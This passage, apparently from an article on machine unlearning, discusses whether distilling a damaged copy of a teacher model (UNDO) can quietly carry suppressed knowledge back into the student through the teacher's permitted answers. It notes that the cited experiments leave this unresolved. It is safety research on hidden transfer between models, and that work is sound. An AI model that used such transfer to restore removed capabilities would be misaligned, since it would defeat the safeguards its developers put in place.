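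The effect still matters to developers who train models on other models' outputs, including those who use distillation to make unlearning last. A student with new random weights has little in common with its teacher, which should limit any hidden transfer. UNDO's student begins as a damaged copy of the teacher, so imitating the teacher's permitted answers could also move its weights back towards the suppressed knowledge. That might help explain why lightly damaged copies relearned faster. Knowledge that survived the damage would also help explain this, and Lee and colleagues' experiments don't separate the two explanations.
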